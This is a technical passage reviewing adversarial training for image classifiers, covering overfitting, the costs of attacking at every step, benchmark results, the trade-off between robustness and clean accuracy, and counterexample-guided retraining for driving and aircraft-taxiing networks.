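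The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and consistency. Suppose that, with two classes, network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack. Its clean loss is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. Network B gives 0.7 in both cases, so its clean loss is 0.357 and the divergence is zero. Training pushes towards the lower total loss. With $\beta = 1$, the totals are 0.332 for A and 0.357 for B, so A is better. With $\beta = 6$, a common setting, A's total rises to 1.46 while B's stays at 0.357, so B is better, even though it is less confident on the clean image.

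According to *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the standard baselines are still PGD training, TRADES and MART, a variant that treats misclassified images specially. Recent experiments give reason to doubt that steadier outputs are always the right target. Wang and Liu measured how far a CIFAR-10 network's scores moved under attack. In an ordinary network, the scores moved further on images where the perturbation caused an error than on other images. After adversarial training, they moved less on the images where it caused an error. Wang and Liu conclude that training already makes the scores steady enough on the images it fails to protect, and that the problem is the position of the decision boundary. Alternatively, the network may have low confidence on these images and give them small scores, which would leave less room for change.

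Wang and colleagues weakened or removed the training perturbations on images whose classification an attack of only 0.8/255 could change. This hardly affected robustness, while clean accuracy depended on the perturbation strength they chose. Weakening the perturbations on all the other images reduced robustness considerably.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on one-step attacks can appear robust but have no resistance to multi-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255. It correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-attacked test images but 0.0% of PGD-attacked ones. Its accuracy on clean images was 90.3%, lower than on the FGSM images, although an attack should not make images easier to classify. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and the network had evidently learned to infer the label from the perturbation,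 an effect known as label leaking.

FGSM tries only one point per image, at the full budget, so the training objective doesn't penalise a high loss anywhere else. Suppose the loss is $0.1 + 4t(1 - t)$, where $t$ is the fraction of the budget used along the FGSM direction. At the image and at the full budget, the loss is 0.1 and the correct class has a probability of 0.90. Halfway between, the loss is 1.1 and the probability is 0.33. Training has produced gradient masking here, because FGSM goes straight to the full budget and misses the peak in the loss, which PGD finds by taking smaller steps.

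The collapse can come suddenly, after robustness has improved for a while. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM examples. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 42.6% at the best checkpoint to 1.5% by the end of training.

Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in 2020 that one-step training can work if the attack begins at a random point in the budget. They recommended a step of 10/255, followed by clipping to the budget. In a longer run of 200 passes through the data, Rice and colleagues found that this step size eventually led to collapse too, and that 7/255 avoided it. The variety of the perturbations may explain the difference. From a random start, a step of 10/255 pushes a value to the edge of its range 62.5% of the time, compared with 43.75% for a step of 7/255. The smaller step leaves more values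 inside the range, where the humps would be.

Mądry and colleagues note that small budgets also reduce the danger, because FGSM then often finds much the same examples as PGD. Whatever the settings, developers can detect the collapse by periodically running PGD on a batch of training images.

### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training has a slower failure, which tests on the training images can't reveal. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on test images, measured with the same kind of attack used in training, peaks and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. With ordinary training, a network usually keeps improving on new images, or at least gets no worse, however long it trains.

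Robust accuracy usually peaks after the first cut in the learning rate, the factor that sets the size of the weight updates. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the rate dropped to a tenth after 100 of the 200 passes through the data. Robust accuracy rose to 56.8% shortly afterwards, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The table gives the clean and robust accuracy at the most robust checkpoint and at the end of training. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

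| Data and budget | Robust, best | Robust, end | Clean, best | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would have kept training. The ImageNet results come from continuing to train a published network, and the final figures fluctuated a lot.

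The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them during training and kept the checkpoint that had the highest accuracy on the attacked images. For a ResNet-18, that checkpoint had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint overall.

Early stopping also changed the ranking of methods. The published robust accuracy of TRADES, 56.6%, came from a checkpoint soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point and tested with the same attack, reached 57.7%. Both checkpoints were chosen on the test images, which inflates their accuracy slightly, but the comparison is fair because it treats both methods alike. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains of nearly all the recent improvements on PGD training.

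They then tried other remedies for overfitting on the ResNet-18. Cutout blanks out a random patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels.

| Remedy | Robust, best | Robust, end |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on absolute weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

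Training on 500,000 extra unlabelled photographs, with labels assigned by an ordinary classifier, was the only method that clearly improved on early stopping alone. It still had to be combined with early stopping, because robust accuracy varied widely from one pass through the training data to the next. Cutting the learning rate more gradually lowered the peak robust accuracy and did not prevent the later decline. Wider networks were more robust, but they also overfitted.

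Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{v} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta + v, x_i + \delta_i, y_i).$$

The change $v$ to each layer's weights may not exceed a small fraction of their norm, such as 0.5%. After attacking the images, the system changes the weights by $v$ to raise the loss on the whole batch, computes the gradient at the changed weights, then restores the original weights and applies the update. Weights that keep a low loss when changed this way lie in a flat region, which tends to help robustness carry over to new images. Computing $v$ in a single step adds roughly one forward and one backward pass to each iteration.

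### Giving the attacker a different objective

Robey and colleagues trace robust overfitting to the loss that the attacker maximises. An attack is meant to produce a wrong answer, but PGD raises the cross-entropy, which can be higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two points. At point A the correct class has a probability of 0.11 and every other class about 0.099, so the answer is right but the loss is 2.21. At point B the correct class has 0.49 and one other class has 0.51, so the answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A and misses the error at B.

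Minimising cross-entropy is sound for the defender, because it is an upper bound on the error rate (up to a constant factor), and lowering an upper bound limits the errors. Raising an upper bound promises the attacker nothing. Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker the margin by which a wrong class leads:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \max_{j \neq y} \left[ z_j(x + \delta) - z_y(x + \delta) \right].$$

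The defender still minimises $L(\theta, x + \delta^*, y)$. This is a bilevel problem, in which the solution of one optimisation enters another with a different objective. If the largest margin is positive, the attack has found an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists within the budget. In practice the attack, called BETA, searches separately for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin, but it too can miss the true maximum.

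Robey and colleagues compared the methods using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 46.7% at the best checkpoint to 39.9% at the last for the PGD-trained network, and from 45.7% to 45.4% for the BETA-trained one. Their attacks did not always rank in the expected order, so the table lists each network's lowest accuracy under any of them.

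| Training | Clean, last | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 75.4% | 40.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.2% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.4% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 77.2% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.3% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 81.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

BETA removed nearly all of the overfitting in this test, but ten-step BETA gains less than one point of robust accuracy over PGD training that stops at the right moment. Robey and colleagues infer that robust overfitting is an artefact of giving the attacker the wrong loss. One architecture and one dataset are not enough to support that conclusion. It also fits poorly with the results of Singla and colleagues, who largely prevented the same overfitting by using low-curvature activation functions, without changing the attacker's loss.

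BETA has a clearer advantage when it is used to test trained networks. Its estimate of robust accuracy was within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's on nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 defences, and BETA ran about five times as fast.

### The cost of attacking at every step

An ordinary training iteration runs the network forward once and backward once. The backward pass carries the gradient back through the layers and computes the gradient for each weight, two tasks that take similar amounts of computation. An attack step requires the forward pass and only the first of these tasks, so it takes about two thirds of the computation of an ordinary iteration. Ten attack steps and one weight update therefore take about 7.7 times as much computation as ordinary training, or 11 times if the software also computes the weight gradients that the attack does not use. Nine times is a reasonable working figure.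 In the earlier Swin Transformer measurements, three attack steps made each batch take 3.9 times as long, which fits the 3 to 4 times that the same calculation gives.

BETA runs the attack once for each wrong class. With ten classes, a ten-step attack takes 90 gradient computations per image instead of 10. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would take 9,990.

One-step training with a random start needs only two forward and backward passes, and it can also take fewer passes through the data. Rice and colleagues reached 46.8% robust accuracy after 50 passes through the data, using a learning rate that rose and then fell. The best checkpoint of their 200-pass run with one-step attacks reached 46.3%. The number of passes through the data needs careful tuning, because too few leave the network undertrained and too many make it overfit. In the table above, the best FGSM checkpoint is 3.3 points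 less robust than the best PGD checkpoint. This is a modest loss for so much less computation, provided that training stops before the collapse.

Other methods spread one attack over several iterations. Shafahi and colleagues proposed in 2019 to take the pixel gradient and the weight gradient from the same backward pass, update the perturbation and the weights together, and repeat this several times on each batch. They shorten training by the same factor, so the total stays close to that of ordinary training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey, describe methods that store each image's perturbation and continue from it on the next pass through the data:

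$$\delta_{e+1} = \delta_e + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x + \delta_e, y)\right).$$

After ten passes, each perturbation has been updated ten times, although most of those updates were computed against earlier versions of the network. The stored perturbations contain as many values as the training images. A variant avoids this storage by starting from the previous batch's perturbation, but that perturbation was computed for different images.

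Attacking fewer images also reduces the computation needed. Standard adversarial training constructs adversarial examples for the entire training set. In *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023) train instead on a small subset selected to represent the whole. This can be combined with an attack that takes less computation per image.

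## What adversarial training achieves and costs

Under AutoAttack with the usual budget of 8/255, the best adversarially trained networks classify about three quarters of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) covers 186 such networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, across four combinations of dataset and budget. The table gives the most robust network for each combination.

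| Dataset | Budget | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four networks use MeanSparse, a step added after adversarial training. When an internal signal is close to its average, MeanSparse replaces it with the average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. A network with the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 leader reached 73.71% without MeanSparse, so nearly all the robustness comes from the training.

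Current methods can probably exceed 62% on ImageNet, because the leaderboard is incomplete and its newest network dates from 2024. Adversarial training of very large transformers on about a billion web images, for example, raised the ImageNet record of the time by 11.4 points.

These robust accuracies are upper bounds, and stronger attacks have reduced some defences' accuracy far below the reported figures. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) describes a defence that did well under AutoAttack and passed a common check for gradient masking. In that check, an attack with no limit on the perturbation started from a blank image, aimed for "cat" and produced cat-like features, which suggested that the defence's gradients were informative. A stronger adaptive attack showed that the gradients were masked, and robust accuracy fell sharply. MeanSparse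 may also mask gradients, because it replaces small variations with a constant, which has zero gradient. The last point or two in the table is therefore less certain than the rest.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy the same network would have had with ordinary training. Bunzel adds this baseline and subtracts it from each robust network's clean accuracy. This difference depends heavily on which ordinary network is used as the baseline. The table gives the average difference in percentage points for three baselines.

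| Dataset and norm | Networks | Best ordinary network | Matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

The best ordinary networks often have a newer architecture or much more training data, so the first comparison includes differences unrelated to adversarial training. That comparison may still matter to a user choosing between products. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, we should compare against a baseline with the same architecture. This comparison gives an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 points.

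Many of those matches are approximate. Robustness researchers favour some very large networks with no published ordinary accuracy, so Bunzel substitutes a related network in 94 of 184 cases. For WideResNet-70-16, for example, Bunzel uses the accuracy of the smaller WideResNet-40-8.

On CIFAR-100, this substitution seems to have produced a wrong baseline. The leading network has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel reports as 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. A similar network, WideResNet-28-10, reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss only 5.6 points. The exact matches avoid this problem and give a range of 4 to 14 points, but the CIFAR-100 average then covers only ten networks.

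Another bias works in the opposite direction, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks had extra training data and their matched baselines generally did not. An ordinary network trained on the same extra images might be more accurate than these baselines, and the true loss of accuracy from robustness would then be larger than measured.

Training the same network with both ordinary and adversarial training avoids most of these difficulties. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) does this for three sizes of XCiT, an image transformer. With ordinary training they reached 80.4% to 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, and adversarial training lowered this by about 10 points. The Swin Transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained lost 7 points. Bunzel's average drop on ImageNet, 8.5 points, lies between the two.

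The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk over time. The robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, 25 points below the best ordinary network of that year. Those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%, less than 14 points below the best ordinary network of that year.

### How far more data and larger networks can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether CIFAR-10 remains unsolved simply because nobody has used enough computation. They trained WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million parameters on between 5 and 100 million synthetic images, using TRADES with ten attack steps. The images came from generators of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the kind that developers of language models use:

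$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Better synthetic images lower $B$ and $E$. Bartoldson and colleagues measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when those statistics match.

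Training takes about $7822\,ND$ operations, compared with $6ND$ for a language model, where $D$ counts pieces of text. The number is high partly because of the ten attack steps and partly because a convolution uses each weight at many positions in the image. With good synthetic data, the network size that minimises the loss for a fixed number of operations grows with the 0.48th power of the computation, and the best dataset size grows with the 0.52nd. With 100 times the computation, the best network is therefore 9 times as large and is trained on 11 times as many images.

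By this rule, earlier work had used networks that were too large and datasets that were too small. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% robust accuracy with the same training computation as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and reached 70.7%. The largest run used 300 million different synthetic images and reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. A network trained only on synthetic images still reached 71.7%.

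The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the best network used. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors common in 2024. An extrapolation this large can't be precise, and it assumes that architectures and training methods stay the same. But it is strong evidence that current methods won't reach 90% through scale alone.

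Scale also helps networks without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image networks, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against perturbations that had no size limit and were made without information about the network. These included changes of colour and contrast, overlaid semi-transparent geometric patterns, blur, noise, and artistic renditions of the same objects. The study measured the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correct answers that a perturbation made wrong.

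A tenfold increase in training data went with a fall of 3.2 points in this rate, and a tenfold increase in parameters with a fall of 13.4 points. Large networks usually have large training sets, however, so each figure includes some of the other's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of data almost vanished:

$$\text{success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46 \log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53 \log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

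The quality of the images may matter more than their number. Attacks succeeded least often, 10.3% of the time, against the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. SigLIP networks trained on about 155 times as many images from the web came close but did no better. These figures are not comparable with AutoAttack scores, because a gradient attack within 8/255 would defeat almost any ordinary network.

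### When the label no longer fits

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the test, as well as the networks, contributed to their predicted ceiling, because an attack within 8/255 might sometimes change a picture so much that the original label is wrong. To check, they took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4, which can interpret images, classified the attacked versions.

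On average, the people gave the original label for about 64% of these images. If they had recognised every image that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%, and GPT-4's would have been 85.31% on the same assumption.

Some of those mistakes were on images that are hard to recognise even without an attack, and a correct answer may be a lucky guess. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore counted an image as valid if one person chose the original label with high confidence, or if two of the four raters chose it. This rule made 727 images invalid, 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, because the picture now seemed to show a different object. The rest no longer showed any object clearly. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the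 estimate for people to 96.46%.

The human average agrees closely with the predicted ceiling of 90%, but this may be partly due to chance, since the average comes from only three people, all involved in the research. The share of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that adversarial images fool people more easily when they come from a robust network. Attacks on a weak network can succeed without altering the visible object, so faulty labels would have little effect on its score.

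### Why robustness costs accuracy

One explanation is that the trade-off is real, and that the most accurate classifier relies on information an attacker can easily change. Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that derives such a trade-off mathematically. To see how it can arise, suppose the correct class is $y = 1$ or $y = -1$. One input value equals $y$ in 95% of cases and $-y$ in the rest. Each of another 100 values only weakly indicates the class, with an average of $0.3y$ and independent noise of standard deviation 1.

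The sum of the faint values has mean $30y$ and standard deviation 10, so a classifier that uses its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every value by 0.6 can shift each faint value's average to $-0.3y$, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. The single strong value has size 1, so a change of 0.6 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses this value alone is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. This robust classifier is almost five points less accurate on clean data than the first, and no amount of training data would change that.

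It is not yet known whether photographs resemble this example. People recognise photographs accurately and tolerate small perturbations, which suggests that a classifier can do both. The human study is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because its attacks were designed to fool the network rather than the people.

There is also evidence that mild adversarial training can raise clean accuracy. *RobustART* (2021) reports that a partial version with a budget of 0.5/255 made transformers and MLP-Mixers, which also process images as patches, more accurate on clean ImageNet images, but made convolutional networks less accurate. This shows that the loss of clean accuracy depends on the architecture as well as the data. It doesn't show that networks could become fully robust without losing clean accuracy, because the budget is an eighth of the usual one for ImageNet.

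A shortage of data is a rival explanation. Of the remedies for robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues tested, only extra images clearly improved on early stopping. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network has a clean accuracy about 2 points below the 96.0% of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, whereas the average loss on CIFAR-10 is 7.6 points. This comparison favours their network, because the ordinary one was trained without synthetic images. Even so, more and better data have raised clean and robust accuracy together, which a fixed trade-off would not allow. But if the fitted ceiling of 90% is roughly right, a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because that is the ceiling even with unlimited data.

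Faulty labels explain part of the remainder, since the 727 invalid images, which no longer fit their labels, make up 28% of the best network's errors under attack. Faulty labels may also lower clean accuracy, because training uses the same kind of attack as the test. If an attack makes a horse look like a deer, adversarial training teaches the network to call the altered image a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that training attacks create such images. This would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that weakening the training perturbations on the most fragile images hardly affected robustness but changed clean accuracy.

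These explanations are compatible, but the data explanation has the best experimental support because researchers have directly varied the amount and quality of data. Nobody has shown how much of the loss would remain with ideal data and valid labels, which is the part a real trade-off would have to explain.

### Classes that cover too much of the input space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric account of why networks remain so much more fragile than people. They consider all inputs to which a network gives one class, such as "cat", a probability above 0.9, and estimate in how many independent directions these inputs vary. Each sample starts as random noise and follows the gradient until the network is 90% sure of the class. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along direction $j$, the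 effective number of dimensions is

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Equal variance in ten directions and none elsewhere gives $d = 10$. If one direction dominates, $d$ is close to 1.

For real CIFAR-10 images of one class, $d$ was about 10, compared with about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the inputs that an ordinary network confidently assigned to one class. Most of those inputs looked like noise to a person. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so a small perturbation is enough to reach it. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, its squared distance from a random point fell from about 500 to about 50 as its number of dimensions rose from very low to the maximum.

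Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have fewer dimensions per class. The most robust networks still had about 250, far more than real images have. In these networks, some samples were recognisable for a few of the classes with the fewest dimensions, such as dogs and horses.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires bringing these dimensions down to the human level. The correlation is clear, but the measurement method may account for some of it. A confidence of 0.9 is typical for an ordinary network, whereas robust networks typically give only 0.6 to 0.7 on images they classify correctly, so a threshold of 0.9 selects more extreme inputs for them. The measured dimension also depends on how far the region lies from the random images where sampling starts. If the region is close, the samples remain similar to those random images, which vary in almost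 every direction, and the measured dimension is higher. Testing the causal claim would require reducing the dimensions directly and checking whether robustness improves.

### Other norms and larger budgets

Adversarial training lowers the loss only for the perturbations it searches, and a budget in one norm allows very few of the perturbations that a budget in another norm allows. An attacker with an $\ell_1$ budget of 10 can turn ten values from black to white, changing each by about 32 times the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Training within that $\ell_\infty$ limit uses only faint changes across the whole image, so it includes no examples like this.

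Talluri tested ten CIFAR-10 networks, all trained for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, against attacks in several norms. Their average robust accuracy across the norms was 12.3 points lower than in the $\ell_\infty$ norm alone. In each network's weakest norm, which was consistently $\ell_1$, it was 23.5 points lower. The paper is inconsistent about the 23.5-point figure. Its abstract describes it as the gap between the average and the worst case, but its results put that gap at 11.2 points. A drop in robustness outside the $\ell_\infty$ norm is still plausible given the arithmetic above. Talluri also cites a 2023 benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. If the attacker could choose the worst of these, the networks did worse than random guessing.

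Architecture can help robustness transfer between norms. Many image networks begin by cutting the picture into patches and processing each patch in a single step. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced this step with a short stack of convolutions and also changed the training scheme. These changes made networks more robust in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and improved robustness even more against attacks not used in training.

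Developers can also train for several norms at once. The attacker may then choose the norm as well as the perturbation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{p \in \{1, 2, \infty\}} \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon_p} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

The direct method runs a separate attack in each norm and trains on the one that gives the highest loss. With three norms and ten steps per attack, that takes 30 gradient computations per image instead of 10. Training on all three attacked images and averaging their losses takes as long, but puts less weight on the worst norm. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* proposes a single attack that, at each step, uses one gradient to work out the best move in each norm and keeps the move that gives the highest loss. A network trained this way is generally less robust in each norm than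 one trained against that norm alone, and Talluri lists training a network to withstand many kinds of attack at once as an open problem.

A larger attack budget in the same norm is a milder change, but robustness still declines steadily. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' adversarially trained Swin Transformer lost 5 to 6 points of robust accuracy for each additional 1/255 between 1/255 and its training budget of 4/255, and nothing in the training objective would stop that decline at 4/255.

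### Random noise and common corruptions

Adversarial training works well against random noise, even far outside its perturbation budget. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 networks on seven datasets. Their main measure is the probability that a correctly classified image stays correctly classified when noise is added. By this measure, adversarial training usually did better than methods designed for random noise, and they conclude that it generally makes networks resistant to noise without separate training for that purpose.

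That conclusion depends on leaving out the images that the network gets wrong without any noise, and adversarial training produces more of those. Multiplying the measure by clean accuracy estimates the share of all images that the network gets right under noise. The estimate is slightly low because noise occasionally corrects a mistake. The table shows this estimate for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise. Each noise level is the largest possible change to any pixel value, so 0.03 is close to 8/255 and 0.12 is about 31/255.

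| Training | Clean | Stays correct, 0.12 | All images, 0.03 | All images, 0.08 | All images, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 85.3% | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |

At the two lower noise levels, both noise-trained networks classify more images correctly than the PGD-trained one. At the highest level, Gaussian training and PGD training are equal. PGD training does better only under harsher conditions, such as Gaussian noise at the 0.12 setting, where the same calculation gives 77% for PGD training and 66% for Gaussian training. Training on noise is therefore the better choice for a developer who expects only moderate random noise, and it is also about ten times faster than PGD training. It is unsuitable when attacks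 are expected, because the network trained on uniform noise had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.3% for the PGD-trained network.

Small changes to adversarial training can shift this balance. Zhang and colleagues tried a variant that finds each perturbation using the divergence from TRADES but trains on the cross-entropy loss. Switching from PGD training to this variant raised clean accuracy from 83.8% to 87.6% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.3% to 44.8%. A more elaborate method, which looks for adversarial examples surrounded by other adversarial examples, gave similar results but took almost six times as long per pass through the data.

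Resistance to noise does not carry over to every common corruption. In 2019 Yin and colleagues compared corruptions by spatial frequency, or how quickly a change varies from one pixel to the next. Noise differs at every pixel, so much of it is high-frequency, while fog and reduced contrast alter large areas together and are mostly low-frequency. Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both helped with high-frequency corruptions but could lower accuracy on fog and contrast. A network trained to be less sensitive to fine detail relies more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog disturbs.

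The size of the change doesn't explain the difference. Halving the contrast around a mid-grey of 0.5 moves a value of 0.9 to 0.7. That change of 51/255 is well outside the training budget, but so is noise of 31/255, which the PGD-trained network mostly withstood. Robustness seems to extend more readily to larger changes of the same kind than to changes of a different kind.

Zimmerli and colleagues found the same result with the geometric overlays from their study of 36 networks. They continued training three ResNet-50s on ImageNet, with a semi-transparent overlay on half of the training images. The networks then handled overlays of other shapes, sizes and rotations, but not overlays in colours that were absent from the training images.

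## Retraining on counterexamples from simulators, verifiers and opponents

Zimmerli and colleagues could retrain their networks on overlays because they knew which perturbation to add. Developers often don't know what will make a network fail. A driving network may miss white cars on forest roads, and a system that steers an aircraft may swerve when the plane's shadow falls across the runway. Neither failure comes from a faint change to every pixel of a training image, so PGD would not produce it. Developers have to search for such failures, and they can use a simulator, an opponent in a game, or a verifier, which is a program that proves or refutes a property of a network.

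The search and the correction form a loop:

1. State a specification, which says what outputs are acceptable for a given set of inputs.
2. Search that set for counterexamples, inputs on which the network breaks the specification.
3. Add the counterexamples to the training data and train again, or change the weights directly.
4. Search again, and stop when the search finds nothing or the time runs out.

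Adversarial training also alternates between attacking the network and correcting it, but it computes new examples for every batch, within a norm budget, and usually discards them after one update. In the loop above, the search runs against a trained network and may take hours, and the counterexamples usually stay in the training set.

### Road scenes

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) applied the loop to squeezeDet, a network that draws a box around each car in an image. Their image generator places one to three cars on a road background. Fourteen values describe each scene, including the background, car models, car positions, brightness and contrast. Because the generator places the cars, it can supply the correct boxes, so nobody has to label the images.

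They measured precision, the share of predicted boxes that match a real car, and recall, the share of real cars that the network finds. An image counted as a counterexample if either was below 75%. After training on 1,500 random scenes, the network had precision and recall of about 98% on new random scenes. Random search still found 103 counterexamples in 10,000 tries.

Dreossi and colleagues compared several ways of choosing scenes. A Halton sequence spreads its points more evenly than random sampling. Cross-entropy sampling repeatedly shifts the search towards scenes like those that caused errors. Another method sampled at random but required a minimum distance between counterexamples. They added 750 counterexamples from each method to the training set and tested the retrained networks on a mixture of other counterexamples from all the methods. For ordinary augmentation, they cropped, mirrored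 or blurred half of the original images.

| Added images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary augmentation | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Random search | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Halton sequence | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| Cross-entropy sampling | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| Minimum distance | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| Error table, 250 images | 76.6% | 88.1% |

The last row uses an error table, which records the features of every counterexample so that developers can look for patterns. In one set of 500 counterexamples, the most frequent pattern was a forest road with a white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. It occurred only 13 times, which is weak evidence that the network misses such cars. But the table did help guide the search. Restricting the generator to the recurring patterns raised the yield from 103 to 329 counterexamples per 10,000 tries, and retraining on 250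 of these images helped almost as much as retraining on 750 from random search.

Some of the gain may come from having more scenes, because the counterexamples are new scenes, whereas ordinary augmentation only alters old ones. Dreossi and colleagues did not include a control network trained on 750 new scenes chosen regardless of whether the original network failed on them.

### Aircraft taxiing

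Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) included that control in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers a plane along the centreline of a runway. A network estimates the plane's position and angle from a camera image, and a hand-written controller steers it. The specification required the plane to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there until the end of a 30-second simulation. The search varied the starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day.

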